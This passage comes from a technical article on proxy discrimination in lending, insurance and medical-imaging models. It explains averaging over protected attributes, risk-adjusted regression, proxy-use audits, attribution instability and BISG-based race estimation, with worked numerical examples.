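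Their test for proxying uses these rankings. If a classifier ranks two members of the same group in the opposite order from the most accurate model that uses S, they take this as a sign that the classifier has distorted the weights of other features to make up for the missing attribute. They tested linear classifiers on three datasets. The gap in the table is the demographic parity gap in favourable predictions.

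| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy, S omitted | Accuracy, S masked | Gap, S omitted | Gap, S masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 82.4% | 82.3% | 16.3 points | 9.2 points |
| German credit, age | 73% | 74% | 23 points | 19 points |
| COMPAS, race | 76.5% | 76.6% | 22 points | 20 points |

Masking barely reduced accuracy and narrowed the gap in all three. On Adult, the gap narrowed mostly because men's rate of favourable predictions fell from 24.3% to 18.8%, while women's rose only from 8.0% to 9.6%. The choice of constant may therefore explain part of the improvement.

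For linear models, omitting S reversed the order of up to 1.6% of same-group pairs, and masking reversed none, as the theory guarantees. Masking helped less for neural networks, which are not separable. On the German data, it reduced their share of reversed pairs from 32.5% to 26.4%.

Both methods can also help when the training labels are biased. Ghili and colleagues describe a college that admits three of four applicants from one group and two of four from another. Although the first group has the higher admission rate, one of its members was rejected with the same test score and activities as an admitted member of the second group. A method that equalises admission rates would admit fewer people from the first group and make the unfairness worse. A model trained with S can learn the harsher treatment as an effect of S, and masking S then removes that effect from the predictions. This works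 best if the bias lowers the chances of everyone in the group by a similar amount.

### Better predictions or better guesses about group

More powerful models can widen the gap between groups for two reasons. First, a flexible model can find relationships between legitimate features and default that a simpler one misses. Second, it can triangulate, combining features to infer a characteristic the lender has excluded. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) tries to distinguish these two effects in US mortgage lending.

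A more flexible model can increase disparity without triangulation. Suppose default risk is 30% for people on low incomes, 10% on middle incomes and 8% on high incomes, regardless of group. Group 1 has 150 people on low incomes, 50 on middle and 100 on high, and group 0 has 50, 150 and 100. A model that fits a straight line across the three income bands predicts 27%, 16% and 5%, so the groups' average predicted risks differ by 3.7 points. A flexible model learns the correct rates, and the difference grows to 6.7 points. Averaging over S would not reduce this difference, because group makes no difference to risk among people with the same income.

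The answers to the two yes/no questions match only for group 1, so a model can triangulate group membership, S, from them. If S predicts default, a flexible model will use the match as a substitute for S, but a simple additive model cannot. Giving S to both models would eliminate the advantage the flexible model gains from the match.

Fuster and colleagues predicted mortgage defaults with traditional and machine learning models, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In their model of the credit market, machine learning increased the disparity in interest rates, and they attributed the increase mainly to the machine learning models' flexibility, not to their ability to infer race. If that is right, preventing lenders from inferring race would leave most of the added disparity in place.

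### Controlling for risk instead of features

Auditors can also make the opposite mistake of controlling for too much. A common test for discrimination is a regression that predicts the decision from group and every recorded feature. If group still has an effect, the auditor suspects unequal treatment. But if the features include an unjustified proxy, the regression will attribute the disparity to that proxy. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) call this included-variable bias, a term from the legal scholar Ian Ayres.

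Suppose all 1,000 loan applicants have the same 15% risk of default, but lender A still denies everyone in the north. A regression that controls for postcode finds no disparity, because the lender treats both groups alike within each postcode. Controlling only for risk makes all applicants comparable and reveals the full difference between the two groups' denial rates, 80% and 20%.

Jung and colleagues propose an alternative called risk-adjusted regression. They estimate each person's risk from all available information, including S, and then compare how the decision maker treats people from different groups who have similar estimated risk. A postcode therefore justifies a denial only as far as it helps predict default. Finally, they test how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

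They applied this to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers could frisk someone they believed was carrying a weapon, and they recorded whether they found one. They frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, so the odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for both minorities as for white people. Controlling for every recorded circumstance reduced this ratio to about 1.2. Controlling instead for the estimated risk of carrying a weapon gave ratios substantially higher than 1.2. Differences in risk could not justify the higher frisk rate for black people, since an estimated 2.7% of the white people stopped were carrying weapons, compared with 1.5% of the black people.

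A simulation helps explain why the two regressions disagreed. The researchers generated artificial stops in which race had no direct effect on frisks, but officers responded to circumstances that poorly predicted risk. The true risk-adjusted odds ratios were 1.6 for black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians. Risk-adjusted regression recovered them almost exactly, while the regression on all the features estimated similar frisk rates across the groups.

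The risk estimates are based on people whom officers chose to frisk. If officers noticed signs of danger that they did not record, the people they frisked were riskier than they look in the data, and the model overstates the risk of those they did not frisk. Jung and colleagues suppose that the data omit a yes/no factor, and they recalculate the disparity under different assumptions about how common it is and how strongly it affects the chance of being frisked and of having a weapon. They report that their conclusions appear to hold even when these effects are substantial.

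Risk adjustment and averaging treat group differences in opposite ways. Under the four default rates above, a lender that denied everyone with a risk of 20% or more would deny all of group 1 and nobody in group 0. Risk-adjusted regression could not detect a disparity, because nobody in one group has the same risk as anyone in the other. Averaging is meant to keep the 10-point group effect out of the prediction. Jung and colleagues include S because leaving it out can misstate people's risk. For instance, women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model without sex overestimates women's risk.

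### Collecting the attribute

The most practical objection to averaging is that it requires recording S for the people in the training data, even though the formula does not need S for a new applicant. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with customers' privacy.

If a smaller but representative sample includes S, the lender can train on that sample and give each person the weight

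$$w_i=\frac{P(S=s_i)}{P(S=s_i\mid x_i)}.$$

In the north, each member of group 1 gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each member of group 0 gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 400 people in group 1 then count as 250, as do the 100 in group 0, and an ordinary model trained on postcode alone learns the averaged risk of 20%. Lindholm and colleagues (2024) derive this method and warn that poor estimates of the probabilities in the denominator could introduce a new bias.

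*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) offers a neural network for portfolios in which only some customers have disclosed S. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) works with records of S that have gone through a privacy mechanism. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) suggest that legislators could require firms to collect and disclose data on protected groups, and to use models that isolate the predictive power of acceptable features.

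### Combinations that rarely occur

Averaging gives small subgroups a large influence on everyone's price. In the invented insurance portfolio, men who smoke hold only 24 policies, with four claims between them. Two more claims from these men would raise the averaged rate for all smokers from 0.200 to 0.246, but would raise the rate that ignores gender only from 0.229 to 0.242.

Some combinations of feature values and S do not occur. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of an insurer that uses education as a feature, with a girls' college as one possible answer. Averaging requires a prediction for men who attended it, but no men did. The insurer could put all the weight on women and charge everyone the price for a woman with the same education, but this fails if another answer is a boys' college. It could drop the feature, or it could assume that gender has the same effect for graduates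 of every college, which no data could confirm. The problem is worst for the strongest proxies, because the better a feature identifies S, the fewer people there are in the combinations that averaging needs.

### Remaining gaps between groups

Averaged predictions can still differ between groups. In the lending population, the average predicted risk is 19% for group 1 and 16% for group 0, because more of group 1 lives in the riskier postcode. Averaging can also produce a larger gap than the postcode-only model does. If group 0 lived mostly in the north, the postcode-only model would predict average risks of 17.8% for group 1 and 17.2% for group 0, while averaging would predict 16% for group 1 and 19% for group 0. Group 0 would then look riskier even though group 1 defaults more often.

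Lindholm and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in simulated health insurance, where claims depended on age and sex. When age and sex were strongly correlated, prices averaged over sex differed more between men and women than prices that ignored sex or prices that used it. Averaging also reduced accuracy. In their main simulation, the mean squared error was 100 for a model that used sex, 197 for one that ignored it and 218 for one that averaged over it.

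They reply that proxy discrimination and unequal group averages are different problems, and that solving one does not generally solve the other. Methods that equalise prices between groups often transform each person's features or price according to their group, as Feldman and colleagues' repair does. Lindholm and colleagues point out that this may itself be direct discrimination.

### Predictive and causal value

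The 5 points that remain after averaging are the postcode's own only in that S does not account for them. Northerners in both groups may have less secure jobs than southerners. The postcode would then be a proxy for job security, and moving someone to the south would not make them safer to lend to. The postcode could also be a proxy for a second protected characteristic, such as age, that the lender left out of the model.

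The averaging formula matches a formula for the causal effect of the features on the outcome only under assumptions about what causes what. Lindholm and colleagues consider these assumptions too demanding for most insurance pricing, because insurers always fail to observe some relevant facts, such as a driver's current state of mind. They justify the method without these assumptions. Their concern is whether a price relies on a statistical guess about S, which it can do just as much when a feature has no causal effect as when it has one.

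## Testing whether the classifier uses the proxy

Averaging over S changes how a lender builds a model, but an auditor who receives a finished model has to find out whether it relies on the proxies among its inputs. Lenders A and B hold the same postcodes, but lender B ignores them and decides by tossing a coin. To detect this difference, the auditor has to examine how each lender's decisions depend on the postcode.

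The internal layers of a neural network raise the same problem. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) describes a simple classifier that predicted patients' sex, age and race from the internal features of a network for reading chest X-rays, with AUROCs of 0.93, 0.82 and 0.77. Nobody had trained the network to recognise these attributes. Suppose an internal layer holds just two numbers, one that tracks fluid in the lungs and one that tracks sex, and the network calculates its diagnosis from the first alone. A classifier could then predict the patient's sex from that layer even though sex has no effect on the diagnosis.

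### Association and influence

Datta and colleagues (2017) proposed a definition of proxy use with two requirements, which Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) review in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*. Some intermediate calculation P inside the classifier must be statistically associated with S, and P must also influence the output. To measure influence, the auditor replaces one person's value of P with that of another randomly chosen person, leaves everything else unchanged, and records how often the decision changes:

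$$\text{Infl}(P)=\Pr\left[\hat{Y}(X)\neq\hat{Y}'(X,P(X'))\right].$$

X and X′ are the features of two people drawn independently, and Ŷ′ is the same classifier rewritten to take P as a separate input.

The postcode carries 0.278 bits of information about group at both lenders. At lender A, a randomly chosen replacement postcode differs from the applicant's own half the time, and the decision changes whenever the postcode does, so the postcode's influence is 50%. At lender B, its influence is zero. Lender B's coin has an influence of 50% but no association with group, so only lender A has an input that meets both requirements.

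A classifier can use a proxy even if its decisions satisfy demographic parity. Suppose lender A reverses 300 of its 400 denials in group 1, chosen at random, so that it denies 100 people in each group. Group can't be inferred from the decisions alone, but 100 people in group 1 are still denied a loan because of their postcode. Yeom and colleagues use a similar example from predictive policing to argue that equal rates can leave the original unfairness in place for some individuals.

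### Proxy use in a linear model

For a classifier, the definition depends on how someone wrote the program. A program that calculates (X₁ + X₂) + X₃ contains X₁ + X₂ as an intermediate step but not X₁ + X₃, although the order of addition makes no difference to the result. Yeom and colleagues remove this problem for linear regression models, which have the form

$$\hat{Y}=\beta_1X_1+\dots+\beta_nX_n.$$

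They define a component as any sum that includes between none and all of each term:

$$P=\alpha_1\beta_1X_1+\dots+\alpha_n\beta_nX_n,\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le1.$$

Association is the squared correlation between the component and S. Influence is the component's variance as a share of the model's:

$$\text{Asc}(P,S)=\frac{\text{Cov}(P,S)^2}{\text{Var}(P)\,\text{Var}(S)},\qquad \text{Infl}(P)=\frac{\text{Var}(P)}{\text{Var}(\hat{Y})}.$$

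The variance comes from the same replacement experiment. If the auditor swaps in another person's value of P, the average squared change in the output is 2Var(P). Dividing this by 2Var(Ŷ), the same quantity for the whole model, gives the formula for influence, so the whole model has an influence of 1. The model has proxy use if at least one component has an association of at least ε and an influence of at least δ, where the auditor chooses ε and δ.

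Suppose a lender calculates a risk score from three yes/no facts, each coded as +1 or −1 and each true of half the applicants. The first (postcode) is whether the applicant lives in the north, and the second (shopping) is whether the applicant shops there. Each has a correlation of 0.6 with group, and the two are unrelated within each group. The third is whether the applicant has missed a payment, which is unrelated to group and to the other two facts. The score is postcode + shopping + 2 × missed payment.

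| Component | Association | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Postcode + shopping | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 0.60 |
| Postcode + shopping + 40% of the missed-payments term | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Whole score | 0.21 | 1 |

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, postcode and shopping together count as a proxy, although neither does alone. With ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, the pair has too little influence to count, but the mixture in the fourth row meets both thresholds. It does so only because missed payments, which are unrelated to group, add to its variance, so the auditor should check what a flagged component contains before drawing conclusions.

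A model has infinitely many components, but Yeom and colleagues show that an auditor can search them efficiently with convex optimisation. They also extend the search to ignore proxies based on a single exempt feature, such as one the business can justify using. In one of the two law enforcement datasets they tested, the strongest proxy left after exempting a feature was much weaker than the strongest proxy overall, so that feature explained most of the proxy use.

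Correlation compares only the groups' averages, so the definition can miss a proxy. In the example of the two yes/no questions, whose answers match only for group 1, suppose a lender codes the answers as +1 and −1 and adds them. Everyone in group 1 then scores 2 or −2, and everyone in group 0 scores 0. Both groups average zero, so every component has an association of zero. But the score identifies everyone's group, and if the lender approves only scores above 1, it approves half of group 1 and nobody in group 0.

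### Statistical, causal and intentional notions

Researchers and lawyers do not agree that association plus influence is the right definition. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveyed earlier definitions and found that they variously use statistical dependence, causal effects and intentions. A statistical definition requires only that the feature predict S. A causal one also requires that the feature affect the output. An intentional one depends on why the decision maker uses the feature.

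These notions give different results for the lenders. Suppose lender A denies northerners because they default more often regardless of their group, and another lender applies the same rule to exclude group 1.

| | Postcode predicts group | Postcode affects decisions | Lender uses it to target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender B | Yes | No | No |
| Lender A, avoiding defaults | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same rule, meant to exclude group 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

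All three lenders would count as using the proxy under a purely statistical definition, the last two under a causal one, and only the last under an intentional one. The last two lenders make identical decisions and differ only in motive.

The causal definitions also differ from one another. Tschantz notes that Kilbertus and colleagues require a proxy to be an effect of S. Country of birth can predict a person's religion but is not caused by it, so it would be a proxy for religion under a correlational definition but not under theirs.

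Prince and Schwarcz define a model as discriminating by proxy if it uses a feature that is useful because it predicts S, even if nobody intended this. In the example with four default rates, the 6 points that the postcode absorbed from group fit this definition.

Tschantz distinguishes this from substitution, in which a model uses a feature because S is unavailable. Suppose a feature and S are unrelated to each other, but each predicts default accurately enough on its own, and S is cheaper to collect. A lender forbidden to use S will switch to the feature, which then substitutes for S but reveals nothing about it. Conversely, a learning algorithm that uses everything correlated with default may use a feature only because the feature predicts S, and would still use it if S were available.

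Tschantz concludes that "proxy discrimination" has no single clear definition and that the term covers a cluster of related concerns. A feature's association with S is the weakest ground for an accusation of proxy discrimination, partly because the association depends on the population. A feature might have no correlation with race worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta.

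### Predicting the attribute from explanations

Many auditors investigate influence with feature attributions, which divide a model's prediction among its features. The most common kind, the Shapley value, is the average change in the prediction when a feature is added, across every possible order of adding the features one at a time. A person's Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's prediction for them and its average prediction.

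*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, Ferrara and colleagues, 2023) defines equal treatment as a model's Shapley values having the same distribution in each group. To test this, the auditor calculates the Shapley values of every feature except S for one set of people and trains a second model, the inspector, to predict S from these values. The auditor then measures the inspector's AUROC on other people. If it is significantly above 0.5, the original model fails the test.

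This test can distinguish lender A from lender B. With a denial coded as 1, each lender's average output is 0.5. Lender A's postcode contributes +0.5 for every northerner and −0.5 for every southerner, and the inspector reaches an AUROC of 0.80. Lender B's postcode contributes nothing, and its coin contributes +0.5 or −0.5, with each value equally common in both groups, so the inspector does no better than guessing.

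Equal treatment is stricter than demographic parity. Suppose everyone in group 1 gets two points for income and one for savings, and everyone in group 0 gets one for income and two for savings. All applicants score three, so the outputs satisfy parity, but the explanations reveal each person's group. Equal treatment implies parity, because the prediction is the sum of the contributions plus a constant, so it must be independent of S if the contributions are.

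Because the test is so strict, failing it reveals little about whether a difference is justified. A lender that predicted repayment perfectly would fail, because the two groups repay at different rates and its predictions would have to differ too. The test has no equivalent of the label baseline. A high AUROC shows that the model relies on features that differ between groups, but the auditor still has to judge whether it should.

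### When two features are nearly interchangeable

After a model fails, the auditor will want to know which feature is responsible. The inspector can suggest an answer, but attributions become unreliable when two features are strongly correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of the following properties:

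- **Faithful:** it matches the attributions of the model it describes.
- **Stable:** it stays the same if someone retrains the model with a different random seed.
- **Complete:** it ranks every pair of features, with no ties.

The proof needs only two trained models that rank the features in opposite orders. Suppose one relies more on postcode and the other more on shopping area. A ranking that always puts postcode first is unfaithful to the second model. A ranking that changes to match each model is unstable, and one that ties the two features is incomplete.

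Such pairs of models arise easily. Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree happens to split on postcode, it captures most of the information that postcode and shopping area share, so later trees gain less from splitting on shopping area. A different random seed can reverse the order. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

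They apply the theorem to an audit that compares a proxy with an innocent feature and flags the proxy if it ranks higher. The outcome for a single trained model is close to a coin toss under three conditions:

1. The two features are strongly correlated.
2. Their average importance over many retrained models is nearly the same, compared with how much the difference varies from one model to the next.
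3. Training is random and has no built-in preference for either feature.

Two auditors who each retrain the model will then disagree half the time. The second condition matters a lot. The table shows how often two retrained models ranked a pair of features in opposite orders in one of the paper's simulations.

| Correlation between features | Equal effects | Effects differ by 0.2 | Effects differ by 0.5 | Effects differ by 1 |
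|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

The boundary is uncertain, because in another simulation in the same paper, also at a correlation of 0.9, the reversals stopped once the effects differed by 0.2. The theorem does not depend on these figures.

The instability can affect customers, because US lenders have to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender that might cite low income under one version of a model and a high ratio of debt to income under a version with another seed. In their simulation, 28% of the stated reasons changed between versions at a correlation of 0.9.

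### Auditing many retrained models

The proposed remedy, called DASH, is to train at least 25 versions of the model with different seeds and average their attributions. This gives up completeness, since two interchangeable features come out as a tie. For features that do differ, the number of models needed is about

$$M=2.71\times\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where Δ is the average difference in importance and σ is the standard deviation of that difference between models. If σ is three times Δ, the auditor needs 25 models. Caraker and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably certify a ranking without training a number of models proportional to σ²/Δ².

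However, an average over 25 models describes the training procedure, while applicants receive decisions from one model. Chance determined which model the lender deployed, but that model's attributions may still be accurate, because it may in fact rely more on the postcode than another model trained the same way. An auditor needs the deployed model's attributions to find out why a particular applicant was turned down, and the average to find out whether the lender's method tends to favour a proxy.

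The contrast between a proxy and an innocent feature also weakens as the two become interchangeable. The postcode has a correlation of 0.6 with group, so any feature with a correlation of 0.99 with the postcode must have a correlation of at least 0.48 with group, which makes it a proxy too. Auditors can avoid part of the problem by judging such features together. In a linear model, the component that contains both has nearly the same association and influence however training divides the weight between them. The overall AUROC of the equal treatment inspector should also change little, even if the feature it identifies as responsible changes from one version to the next.

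### Race in medical images

Much of the evidence on encoded and used attributes comes from medical imaging. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images, which radiologists generally believed was impossible. On data from sources not used in training, the networks reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

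The researchers then tested whether age, sex, disease or body build could explain the networks' predictions of race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61, and all four factors together reached only 0.65. The networks still predicted race after the researchers removed the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, and they usually predicted it almost as well from one ninth of the image as from all of it. The information is therefore spread throughout the image, which makes it hard to remove.

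Results were different for heart ultrasound videos. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well at other hospitals but race much less accurately. Its experiments suggested that the networks predicted race through known differences between the patient populations.

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to recognise race, so their results concern what the images reveal. Glocker and colleagues (2023) instead studied a network trained to detect disease, using two collections of chest X-rays. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) reports that this network separated sick from healthy patients about equally well in each race group, but made different kinds of errors across groups at a shared cut-off. Some of these differences shrank when Glocker's team resampled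 the test patients to balance race, age and disease rates. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), earlier work also found race about as strongly encoded in disease networks as in a network trained on ordinary photographs, so learning to diagnose disease had added little, if anything, to the encoding of race.

Brown and colleagues (2023) introduced shortcut testing, in which the researcher trains a network to predict both the disease and the attribute, varies how strongly the network encodes the attribute, and checks whether the gap between groups changes too. If the gap changes, the network is probably using the attribute as a shortcut. This test is more direct than reading the attribute from a finished network, but it requires retraining the network many times.

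### Removing the attribute and measuring the loss

A less demanding test removes S from a network's internal features and measures how much worse the diagnosis becomes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* for 24 patient attributes, ten X-ray findings and six pretrained models, using 230,697 images from one Boston hospital. They used linear regression to subtract the part of each embedding that the attribute predicts, then retrained a linear classifier for each finding.

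| Attribute | AUROC for predicting it from the embedding | Average loss of diagnostic AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The classifiers relied on different attributes from the ones that were easiest to read from the embeddings. The strength of an attribute's association with the finding in the patient records mattered much more, and explained about half the variation in the loss. For instance, heart failure often accompanies fluid in the lungs, so a classifier can use signs of one to detect the other.

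Kim and colleagues retrained the classifiers after each removal, which makes a small loss weaker evidence that the original classifier didn't use the attribute. If the embedding held the same information elsewhere, the original classifier could have relied on race and the retrained one could have done just as well without it. The removal was also linear, like the subtraction that backfired in the chest tube study, and a small neural network could still predict sex and race from the altered embeddings, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91. A nonlinear removal method gave the same ranking of the five attributes tested, with sex and race mattering least.

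### Shortcuts and shared biology

A large loss also has more than one explanation. A retinal image model may have been using age as a shortcut, or removing age may also have removed signs of glaucoma, since glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Ritvij Sharma (2026) separates the two by pairing each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age. Within these pairs, age and sex cannot help to predict disease. If removing them still hurts the diagnosis, they must overlap with real signs of disease. If the loss disappears, the classifier was using them as a shortcut.

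Removing any two directions from an embedding can slightly reduce accuracy, so Sharma subtracted the average loss caused by removing directions for randomly reassigned ages and sexes. Removing the real age and sex directions reduced the AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and diagnosis. The largest losses, 0.03 to 0.09 across the three models, were on PAPILA, a glaucoma dataset whose healthy patients are younger than its sick ones. Matching the healthy and sick patients on age eliminated this loss.

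For an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, matching on age alone left a loss of 0.002 to 0.008, which an auditor might have mistaken for shared biology. Matching on sex as well removed the loss. None of the combinations tested with full matching showed an overlap larger than 0.005, the smallest the test can reliably detect. When Sharma added an artificial overlap to the embeddings, the measured loss grew with its size, as it should. The PAPILA result is less certain because it is based on only 79 pairs, too few to also match on sex.

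These results appear to conflict with Kim and colleagues' study, in which sex played a negligible role. The difference may be because Kim and colleagues averaged over ten findings, whereas Sharma tested particular diseases, and a shortcut that helps with one diagnosis may not show up in an average. The hospitals also differed in how strongly disease was associated with age and sex. Sharma did not test race.

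Fine-tuning can strengthen a model's shortcut without visibly changing its accuracy. When Sharma fine-tuned a retinal model on PAPILA, the model's AUROC for glaucoma stayed the same, but its scores for healthy eyes followed age almost twice as closely as before. An audit of the original model would therefore not cover a version that a hospital has fine-tuned.

### Gaps that remain without the attribute

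If a classifier's use of S caused the gap between groups, removing S should narrow it. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested this on chest X-rays by applying LEACE to sex, race and age together. They measured how often classifiers labeled sick patients healthy. The excess rate of these errors for patients under 40 fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with one pretrained model and from 13.6 to 10.1 with another. The excess for Black patients over white patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with the first model, but the confidence interval included zero, and it hardly changed with the second. The test therefore supports a role for age in these errors but doesn't settle whether race has one.

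Kim and colleagues found no improvement for race. The difference in AUROC between the best and worst of four race groups averaged 0.071 before they removed race and 0.070 afterwards. Lotfinia and colleagues point out that this difference is a flawed measure of unfairness, because the best group will score higher than the worst by chance even if a model works equally well for everyone.

Lotfinia and colleagues compared race groups within each of two hospitals and found no significant difference in AUROC for any of their 117 chest X-ray classifiers. At the shared cut-off, however, the false-alarm rate differed significantly in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other, with typical gaps of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. The same pattern appeared when they replaced the pretrained network with one with random weights, so such a gap can arise without the network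 having learned to recognise race.

Two groups can have equal AUROCs but unequal error rates when one group's scores are higher overall, for sick and healthy patients alike. How hospitals take the images may contribute to this. Lotfinia and colleagues cite work by Lotter, who narrowed a racial gap in missed diagnoses by setting separate cut-offs for X-rays taken from the front and from the back, without changing what the network encoded about race.

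## Audits that must estimate group membership

The hospital studies could compare race groups because the hospitals had recorded their patients' race. Most US lenders have no such records, because federal rules generally forbid them to ask about race or ethnicity, except for mortgages, where another law requires them to ask. Auditors who test car loans or credit cards for racial disparities therefore have to estimate each borrower's race from other data. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) showed in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that estimating race can distort the measured disparity even if the estimated probabilities are correct.

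### Estimating race from surname and address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) came out of research on disparities in health care. It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, usually from census tables, and updates that share using the person's address. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(S=1\mid \text{surname, place})=\frac{P(S=1\mid \text{surname})\,P(\text{place}\mid S=1)}{\sum_{k}P(S=k\mid \text{surname})\,P(\text{place}\mid S=k)}.$$

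Here P(place|S=1) is the share of all group 1 members who live in that place.

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group 1. In the lending example, 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 live in the north. For a northern applicant, multiplying the surname and location shares gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for group 1 and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for group 0, so the probability of group 1 is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or 86%. For a southern applicant with the same surname, the probability is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.32), or 27%. A later version, BIFSG, adds the first name in the same way.

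The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) points out that people may live near relatives who share their surname. If everyone in group 0 with this surname belonged to one family living in the north, the correct probabilities of being in group 1 would be 55% for northerners with the surname and 100% for southerners with it.

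The CFPB relied on such estimates in a series of cases against car lenders. In the first, in 2013, the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million to borrowers. Republican staff in Congress called the analysis "junk science". Studies of mortgages, where lenders record race, found that BISG tended to overstate disparities, and Chen and colleagues tried to explain why.

### Assigning everyone their likeliest group

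The simplest estimator labels each person with their most likely group and compares decisions between the labelled groups. If postcode is the only proxy, every northerner gets the label "group 1" and every southerner "group 0".

Lender A denies every northerner and no southerners, so the estimated gap in denials is 100 percentage points, although the true gap is 60. The audit mislabels 200 people, and its errors correlate with the decisions because both depend on postcode. It counts the 100 group 0 members in the north, who are all denied, as group 1, and the 100 group 1 members in the south, who are all approved, as group 0.

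To find the error in general, take everyone with the label for one group. Let w be the share of them who actually belong to the other group, and let m be the share of the group's true members who lack the label. Let d_right, d_wrong and d_missed be the denial rates of correctly labelled members, wrongly included outsiders and missed members. The estimated and true denial rates are

$$\text{estimated}=(1-w)\,d_{\text{right}}+w\,d_{\text{wrong}},\qquad \text{true}=(1-m)\,d_{\text{right}}+m\,d_{\text{missed}}.$$

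Subtracting gives a shorter form of Chen and colleagues' result:

$$\text{error}=w\,(d_{\text{wrong}}-d_{\text{right}})-m\,(d_{\text{missed}}-d_{\text{right}}).$$

The first term compares people with the same label (neighbours, in this example) who belong to different groups. The second compares members of the same group who live in different places. For group 1 under rule A, the first term is zero because all northerners get the same answer, and the second adds 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, or 20 points. For group 0, the second term subtracts 20 points.

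Under rule C, likeliest-group labels give the correct gap of 80 points, but only because two errors happen to cancel. The lender approves the 100 group 0 members in the north, which lowers the estimated denial rate for group 1 by 20 points. It also approves the 100 group 1 members in the south, but the estimate leaves them out, which raises the rate by 20 points.

### Weighting by probability

Chen and colleagues proposed counting each person partly towards each group. A northerner counts as 0.8 of a person in group 1 and 0.2 of a person in group 0. Let Z be the proxies, let D be 1 for a denial and 0 for an approval, and let M_k be 1 for members of group k and 0 for everyone else. In a large sample, the weighted estimate of the group's denial rate differs from the true rate by

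$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[P(S=k\mid Z)\,D]}{P(S=k)}-\frac{\mathbb{E}[M_k\,D]}{P(S=k)}=-\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Cov}(M_k,D\mid Z)\right]}{P(S=k)}.$$

The covariance is positive if, among people with the same proxies, the lender denies group members more often than non-members. The error equals the average covariance divided by the group's share of the population, with the sign reversed.

Under rule A, everyone in a postcode receives the same decision, so the covariance is zero and weighting gives the correct gap of 60 points. Under rule C, the people denied are the 80% of northerners who belong to group 1. The covariance is 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the north and zero in the south, an average of 0.08. Dividing by group 1's share of 0.5 gives an error of −16 points, so the estimated denial rate for group 1 is 64% instead of 80%. For group 0 the error is +16 points, so the estimated rate is 16%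 instead of zero. The estimated gap is therefore 64 − 16 = 48 points.

The table also includes a lottery lender, who denies a random 80% of each group in the north and nobody in the south. The entries for lender D are based on the assumption that the approval rates hold within each postcode.

| | True gap | Likeliest-group labels | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 60 points | 100 points | 60 points |
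| Rule B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule C | 80 points | 80 points | 48 points |
| Rule D | 18 points | 30 points | 18 points |
| Lottery | 48 points | 80 points | 48 points |

Weighting is correct when the decision adds no information about group beyond what the proxies provide, which holds for every lender here except C. It understates lender C's gap because that lender treats members of group 1 more harshly than their neighbours. Weighting can also overstate a gap, as in one of Chen and colleagues' examples, where a lender slightly favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood but approves far more people in the richer neighbourhood, where the other group is concentrated. The true gap is 10 points, but weighting gives 18, and labelling each person with their most likely group gives 46.

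If a classifier uses only the features X, an auditor who estimates group probabilities from all of X can measure the gap between groups correctly by weighting by those probabilities. BISG uses only surname and address, so the weighted estimate will usually be wrong if the lender considers income and incomes differ between groups among people with the same surname and address.

### A test on mortgage applications

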